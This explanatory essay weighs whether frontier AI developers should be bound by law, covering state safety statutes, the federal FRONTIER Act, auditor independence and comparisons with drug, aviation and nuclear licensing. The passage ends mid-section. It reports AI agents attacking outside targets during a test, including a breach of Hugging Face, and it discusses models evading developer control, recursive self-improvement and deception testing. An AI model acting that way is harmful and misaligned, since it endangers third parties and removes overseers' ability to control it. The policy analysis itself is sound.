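# Should AI developers be regulated once the risks are publicly acknowledged? The positions, the legal instruments and the role of legislators

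## What has been acknowledged, and why it raises the question of law

Frontier AI regulation is the existing and proposed law governing companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, where nearly all such law at the federal level is still only proposed. For years the main dispute was whether the danger was real. The heads of several leading developers now say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and at least one has asked for legislation. Whether binding law should follow is a separate question, because a person can accept every warning and still think a statute would do no good.

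A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on a large body of examples, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. More capable models have generally needed more computation to train, so legislators usually identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (10^26 is a common threshold). The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

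Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's definition, quoted in Colson's *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously—Washington Must Too*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) does not mention economics and requires performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Superintelligence means a system that exceeds human ability across most fields.

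"Catastrophic risk" has no single definition. Sotala and Yampolskiy used it for something that might cause ten million or more deaths, and kept "existential risk" for threats of human extinction. Recent American bills apply it to a foreseeable risk of mass death or injury, or of very large damage, with thresholds far below ten million deaths. A company head and a legislator may therefore use the same phrase for events of very different sizes.

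### Who has said what

Academics made the argument well before the companies took it up. Sotala and Yampolskiy described two ways AGI could lead to disaster. In one, people hand more and more decisions to AGIs because machines are cheaper and faster, until replacing the machines is no longer practical. In the other, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or intelligent, for instance by improving their own software. In either case, indifference to human survival would be enough to cause disaster, even without malice.

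Their survey of possible responses includes doing nothing, regulating research and relinquishing it altogether. They argued that doing nothing requires confidence in at least one of four propositions: AGI is very remote; it would pose no major risk; very little effective work is possible yet; or the destruction of humanity would not matter. They found none of these secure. Experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive, which suggested that nobody could forecast it reliably or justifiably be sure that it was near or far off. The proposals for regulation they gathered ranged from university review boards like those in medical research to a treaty that would oblige states to regulate dangerous research, or even suspend it, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". They counted regulation among the more promising medium-term options but thought it unlikely to come soon, because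 mainstream academic opinion did not then regard AGI as a serious threat.

According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI evident to the public and policymakers. They added that full AGI might follow such a moment faster than governments could negotiate a treaty.

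Company leaders began to acknowledge the risks in earnest in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and he recommended a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.

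A group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about the "serious risks" of the technology, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. That September Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to the Senate that many leading figures in the field thought AGI could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Colson, who runs an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, reported that policymakers in Washington had until then mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor.

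In 2026 the statements became more frequent and came from more senior people. Amodei opened the year with a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if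 that ever became necessary. The signers did not ask for a slowdown itself, so their request was narrower than much of the comment on it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had attacked outside targets during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among developers in democratic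 countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said they agreed, but what they agreed to is less clear. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. President Donald Trump responded two days after the essay by calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

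By November the request was for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for it: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Some elected officials now acknowledge the risks too. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for leader of the new Senate majority that every day without action moved the country closer to dangers such as war, blackouts and acts of terror. He asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

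### Possible, likely, or beyond control

These statements differ in meaning. A speaker may be acknowledging that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, or that the makers of the technology cannot control it.

Most of the corporate statements describe the risk only as possible. The May 2023 sentence gave no probability or date. Amodei's September essay comes closer to claiming that harm is likely, because it describes a mechanism and gives a period of months, but the claim is conditional on AI becoming more capable without better safeguards. In the sequel, he objected to treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small.

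The claim that AI developers cannot control what they are building comes mainly from former employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Amodei rejects the general claim. He believes that safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he concedes that recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

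The difference matters because each claim would justify a different kind of law. The mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify making companies test their models and report what they find. A likely catastrophe would justify heavier burdens, including delay. If nobody can control the systems, safety plans and audits would not help, and the sensible course is not to build them. An advocate of prohibition who cites the company heads as witnesses therefore attributes to them a stronger claim than they have made. So far they have admitted a serious possibility of catastrophe, which grows if nobody restrains the pace of development.

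### From acknowledgement to law

The reasoning that leads from a warning to a statute usually goes unstated. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The harm would be grave.
2. It would fall on people who have not consented to the risk.
3. Society cannot rely on the developer alone to prevent it.
4. Law can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, the law should bind AI developers. Anyone who rejects one of the premises can dispute that conclusion without accusing the company heads of lying.

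The public statements most directly support the claim that the harm could be grave, but a grave harm may also be very improbable. Sotala and Yampolskiy addressed this by comparing AGI to an asteroid strike. On one of the higher estimates, an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization strikes once in a hundred thousand years. The chance of a strike within the next century is then below 0.1 per cent, yet people still think asteroid defence worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI within a century considerably more probable than that. The comparison supports research well, because research is cheap. It gives less support to a statute that imposes large costs, since the case for one depends more on how probable the harm is.

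Politicians appeal to consent. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote that the American people, not a handful of technology leaders, should decide how AI develops (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Amodei likewise writes that society must have a say. But people don't individually consent to power stations or aircraft either. Legislatures give or refuse consent on everyone's behalf, so a legislature that examined the risk and chose to permit it would have answered the objection that the public never consented. Lack of consent is therefore a reason for a public decision, but it doesn't settle what that decision should be.

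The premise about relying on developers can be read harshly, to mean that companies will not take enough care, or more mildly, to mean that they would like to but cannot while their rivals press on. Amodei's essays give evidence for the milder reading. He describes commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom, and says that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. On disclosure, Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that, however long Anthropic's risk reports grow, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The November essay also contains the best argument against the need for law. Amodei claims that good practice spreads without compulsion, because recruits and customers favour the company that adopts it and competitors then copy it. If that effect is as strong as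 he says, there is less need for law, but his own request for legislation suggests that he does not think it strong enough.

Public warnings help least with the last premise, because training models gives people no special knowledge of what a statute would achieve. The literature has contained doubts on this point from the start. John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should fund safe research instead of regulating, partly because countries would race one another and partly because AGI research, unlike a nuclear programme, could be done in a garage. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them. In the same year, Matthew Scherer in effect answered the garage argument by pointing out that large corporations, which a government can find, were coming to dominate the field. Events have favoured Scherer on this point, since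 the developers now issuing warnings are large companies with large data centres, but the worry about evasion and foreign rivals remains.

Five positions have formed around these premises.

- **Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits:** its supporters accept all four premises, and think that law is most likely to be worth its cost when it makes developers show what they are doing.
- **Government approval and the power to stop a system:** its supporters also accept all four, but they trust developers less and would not let a company decide alone that its own model is safe to release.
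- **A pause and a ban on superintelligence:** its supporters accept the gravity of the harm, the lack of consent and the unreliability of developers in their strongest forms, and hold that only prohibition would reduce the risk enough.
- **No new law aimed at AI developers:** its supporters deny that such a law would be worth its cost, and some of them deny the gravity of the harm as well.
- **Waiting for evidence, with triggers fixed in advance:** its supporters withhold judgement on how grave the risk is and whether law would reduce it, and want legislators to say now which findings would decide the matter.

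### The route to a binding rule in the United States

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it on, or it can take no action, which is how most bills end. A bill that gets out of committee needs a place on the chamber's timetable and a majority of votes, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to close debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the two-year Congress ends, or the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even a signed statute may set little more than an outline, because Congress often leaves the detail to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and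 issues a final rule, which companies must obey but can challenge in court.

The main AI package of 2026 shows how slowly legislation can move. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety provisions, now called the FRONTIER Act, went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

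At the start of December 2026 Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and the White House has a voluntary accord with the industry. The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for legislation in Congress. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and on 1 December their senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader. His spokeswoman has promised "comprehensive legislation". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select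 committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill still pending then must be reintroduced. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of closing debate on their own. Any bill that passes will go to a president who has spoken in favour of "kill switches" for dangerous systems and against burdensome regulation.

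## The case for disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

Developers train frontier models, test them and see their failures first. Outsiders learn mostly what the developers choose to publish, as Amodei conceded when he wrote about Anthropic's risk reports. Supporters of disclosure therefore hold that the law should first of all make developers reveal what they know about their models' dangers and let somebody else check it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Steven Shavell's 1983 economic argument that people who engage in a risky activity know more about its risks than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

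Legislators can vote for disclosure without first settling how dangerous AI is. If the risk is small, test results checked by outsiders will tend to show it, at modest cost, and the case for harsher law will weaken. If the risk is large, the same results will give early warning and supply the evidence for harsher law. Licensing would waste a good deal of time and money if the risk were small, and inaction could be disastrous if it were large. Representative Trahan reasons in much this way. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she puts reporting and auditing first because Congress can take up many other policies once it has "visibility into these models".

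The claim that disclosure is useful either way is true only if some regulator, court, insurer, customer or legislature would act differently after reading a developer's reports. Most proposals therefore attach penalties to the duty to report, and the leading federal bill also includes an emergency power.

OpenAI has endorsed laws of this kind. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed that Congress copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal statute that would displace the state versions. It also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. Support from a company that the law would bind makes the law easier to pass, but it is also a reason to check whether the law would require more than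 the company already does.

### How the mechanism is meant to work

The developer first publishes a safety framework, stating which capabilities it would regard as dangerous (giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example), how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The law then requires the developer to keep these commitments, which would otherwise be voluntary, although the developer may still decide how demanding they are.

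The developer publishes a report on each model at or before its release. In California, every frontier developer must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Readers can compare the report with the framework. If a company promised in March to test whether its models could help with cyberattacks, and its June report includes no such test, it could be asked to explain the omission.

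Testing before release will miss some dangers, so developers must also tell the authorities what goes wrong afterwards. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, which gives engineers time to establish what happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, because the people warned may still be able to prevent harm.

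If a developer keeps quiet about an incident, its own staff may be the only people who know. Disclosure laws therefore forbid companies to punish employees who report a danger, a protection that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for in 2024. California's law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

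An audit gives an outsider access to the company's records and staff. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework, or can go further and judge whether the framework was adequate. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, so an audit of compliance alone may find no problems even when the model is dangerous.

The penalty comes last and gives the company a reason to file honest reports on time. Without an audit, it can apply only to falsehoods and omissions that come to light in some other way, often because an employee speaks up.

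### The state laws

California first tried a stronger law, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, submit to a yearly outside audit, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

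Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency backed by outside checks. SB 53, which he signed that September, keeps the disclosure, the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It contains no duty to withhold a model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Later bills have copied its definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

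New York's RAISE Act follows the same design but sets a tighter deadline, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 restores the audit requirement. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the statute does not name a body to license them.

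California has responded to the shortage of auditors with a system for approving them. SB 813 sets up an official designation for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check an AI developer's safety practices, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither measure requires developers to hire them. Illinois has created demand for auditors but has no system for approving them. Connecticut has added a pilot scheme with up to five approved organisations, in which a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case.

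| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Never: vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, report on each model, incident reports (15 days or 24 hours), whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
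| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Bodies that seek designation as verification organisations | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods | Designation by 2028 |
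| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration with the state | By 2029 |

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. In the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer's duties depend on its size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that these duties accumulate, so the largest companies bear all of them.

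| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; yearly audit of compliance; regular summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; registration |
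| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The bill uses California's figures for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion, and requires the harm to arise from a single incident of one of three kinds. In the first, a model gives someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. In the second, a model acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model evades the control of its developer or user.

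Under the federal bill, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Critical incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model. California's law counts those two only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so near misses would count.

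In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. California's list might not cover an event of this kind if no one was injured. The federal bill's list probably would, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

The yearly audit of a large developer checks only whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework. A very large developer must hire a verification organisation, which has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and everything the company does under it, achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each.

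The test is more permissive than its name suggests if it is read as a comparison of expected values. A model then passes if its expected benefit is greater than the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. A model with expected benefits of $500 billion would pass even if it carried a one-in-ten chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is only $100 billion. The test also does not distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk, so it does not answer the complaint that the public never consented.

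The reporting deadlines are short by the standards of regulation. The verification organisation sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it will make any corrections, and the organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must file its response with the Under Secretary and publish the report with permitted redactions. If the organisation later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

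A developer that broke these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue to collect it. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. The smallest company in the top tier takes in about $1.7 billion a year on average, so a penalty of that size would hurt it, but filing a report two days late would cost it very little.

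Under section 8, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A verification organisation that finds such a risk in a model with inadequate safeguards must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without prior notice if there is no time for it. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on fresh findings.

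Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. Under the section, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

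The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and their figures are easily confused. Hendrix reports that the draft defined a large frontier developer as a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. The bill's test combines a lower revenue figure with spending, so it covers a company that has spent billions before it earns much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the draft's verification organisations as licensed by CAISI; the bill gives that task to the Under Secretary. California's 15-day deadline for incidents does not appear in the bill.

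DLA Piper's *US Federal* noted that the draft would also have protected whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, a serious gap in a system that relies so heavily on developers' reports about themselves. The text may change again. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, notable chiefly for its treatment of state laws, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

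### Who picks the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verification organisation. The organisation would have a reason to be lenient if it hoped for repeat business, and a developer that disliked its approach could try another. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another. Investors relied on the ratings, but many of the securities were backed by mortgages that borrowers could not repay.

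The bill has some protection against this. An organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check the findings.

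Another provision, however, would make a licensed organisation immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One practical argument for immunity is that few firms could insure themselves against a disaster on this scale. But the threat of a lawsuit helps keep financial auditors careful, and these auditors would have little reason to fear one over a catastrophe.

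Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign an evaluator to each evaluation. A company could object that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn their pay by completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and could not sell advice to the companies they assessed. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

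This would remove the incentive to shop for a friendly auditor, but the precedents only partly support it. Listed American companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay those auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the review of new medicines, but the Food and Drug Administration does the reviewing and decides whether the medicines may be sold. The accounting model therefore offers less independence than Kalkar and colleagues want, and the drug model gives the government a power of approval that supporters of disclosure do not generally ask for.

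Changing who pays would not solve another problem, which is that few people are qualified to do the work. Many of them have worked for the developers or move in the same professional circles, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that this group shares the same assumptions about which risks matter. They propose professional certification, codes of conduct and a wider range of expertise, but admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones. They also have an interest of their own, since they work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation and would gain from a law that paid for more of it.

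### What the auditor measures against

Financial auditors check accounts against rules that accountants have refined over generations, but auditors of frontier AI have very few such rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. They add that a well-trained evaluator may still use a bad test. An evaluator can administer a deception test correctly and learn nothing about whether the model would deceive its developer in ordinary use.

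The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments within 180 days of enactment. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Without common standards, two organisations might well win licences with different benchmarks and methods, and a developer could hire whichever organisation suited it, which would worsen the problem of choosing the auditor.

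Frequent model releases add to the difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues use an estimate that leading laboratories release a model about every two months, so a six-monthly report could be three models out of date. A finding about one version should not carry over to the next without a new review. The bill's supplementary reports would help if the verification organisation learned of the changes quickly enough to write them.

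The paper's answer is to phase the duties in. A standards body would decide what evaluators can already measure reliably and, at first, make only those measurements compulsory. Where no sound method existed, evaluators would have to say so openly. They could also return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass by withholding information.

An auditor can establish today whether a developer ran the tests it promised, protected its model weights and reported its incidents. It is much less able to make the central judgement in the FRONTIER Act, whether a model's benefits outweigh the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. An honest auditor might have to report every six months that it could not tell. The bill requires it to describe the limits of its assessment, but attaches no consequence to them. A legislature that wanted reliable audits soon would do better to start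 with compliance, as Illinois has, and add a test of adequacy once a method for it exists.

### Whether disclosure stops anything

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish its report on a model when it releases the model. An accurate report would satisfy this part of the law even if its contents were alarming. The verification organisation can recommend corrections, and the developer must reply in writing. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives penalises missing or misleading replies, but it contains no express penalty for declining to follow the recommendations.

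Kalkar and colleagues defend this division of labour. They treat an evaluator's findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the decision about what to do with them to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. This makes sense, because a private body with a government licence has no obvious right to decide how much danger the public should tolerate, and an evaluator whose every criticism halted a product would be under enormous pressure not to criticise. Evidence can also have consequences without a regulator. A company that released a model against a written warning would be poorly placed to defend itself before a jury, and an insurer that had seen the warning could refuse cover or charge more for it.

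These effects depend on people being able to read the findings. The bill lets developers redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and their methods of preventing risk, and it exempts assessments held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model can help make a weapon would be dangerous. The Under Secretary could inspect the unredacted reports and rule on whether a developer had hidden too much, but a customer or an insurer would see only the public version and would have to trust officials to check the rest.

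Supporters also reply that the emergency order lets the commerce secretary act on what the reports reveal. Anthropic has circulated a similar draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

The power to issue such an order answers the charge that these laws produce only paperwork. Its weakness is that the risk must be "imminent", while some of the dangers developers describe, such as recursive self-improvement, could build up gradually. A secretary who waited until such a risk was plainly imminent might act too late, and one who acted earlier would have to persuade a court that the finding was not arbitrary. Unless the secretary intervenes, the developer can decide on release without outside approval.

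## The case for government approval and the power to stop a system

Under prior approval, also called licensing, nobody could release a frontier model until a public authority permitted it. Some supporters also want the government to be able to switch off a system that is already running.

Supporters of government approval argue that some of the harm AI could cause cannot be undone. Most product law works after the harm is done. A faulty car injures some people, the maker recalls it and pays the victims, and engineers correct the design. This is tolerable when the early accidents are small enough to learn from and the company can pay for them. A model that helped someone spread an engineered virus would meet neither condition, and if the developer had published the model's weights, it could not take them back. Somebody therefore has to check the model before release, and a company that loses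 business with every week of delay has a motive to check too quickly.

A coalition of advocacy groups made part of this case in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' warnings. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government should write those standards because leading companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endanger users. They said that neither the public nor lawmakers could really tell whether companies were following even their own safety commitments. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment. They did not explicitly ask for licences, and a government can enforce binding standards through fines alone.

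People often conflate four powers. The power to test lets officials examine a model and obliges the developer to hand over what they need. The power to require changes lets them order a repair, such as a stronger filter on questions about pathogens. The power to refuse release lets them keep a model off the market, and the power to shut down lets them stop one that people are already using. Officials who can only test may find that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

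### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

In the United States, a company needs a federal regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, put a new type of airliner into service or run a nuclear reactor. Supporters of approval ask why AI should be exempt if its makers think it could kill more people than any of these.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a drug mainly on trials its maker has run. After laboratory and animal tests, the maker gives the drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, and finally, often, to thousands. The maker must show by "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations, that the drug works for a stated use, and the FDA must find that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal court of appeals. A frontier model, by contrast, has no single stated use. People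 use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and ask about chemistry, so it is hard to say which trial would be the right one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, its production and each aircraft. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, FAA guidance sets a limit of about one in a billion per hour of flight, and no single fault may be enough to cause it. No manufacturer could fly a billion hours to check this, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the figures. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation requires parts with known failure rates and good reason to think that they fail independently. Nobody knows how to divide an AI model into parts like that, and a second copy used to monitor the first would probably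 share its faults.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses whether a reactor gives "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The applicant calculates how the plant would respond to each accident on a list, such as a burst cooling pipe. For decades the rules have required the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after such a loss of coolant. The commission's staff can check the applicant's calculations because they can use physics to work out how a burst pipe would affect the temperature. AI has no agreed list of accidents, and no theory that predicts from a model's weights what it will do in an untested situation.

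These comparisons support requiring approval much better than they support any particular test. Supporters can reply that regulators did not begin with today's methods. Congress first required proof that drugs were safe in 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Critics can use the same history, since accidents taught regulators what to test for and an AI regulator would have few accidents to learn from. But if the first accident could be the worst, the regulator has to learn from near misses and experiments instead.

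Approval can also fail. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system acted on a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. It needed the power to stop aircraft already in service because its approval had been wrong.

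Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, prefers a comparison with banking. Bank regulators do not approve each loan. They make a bank hold more capital as its risks grow. Mehta would scale the controls on a model in a similar way, using a figure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

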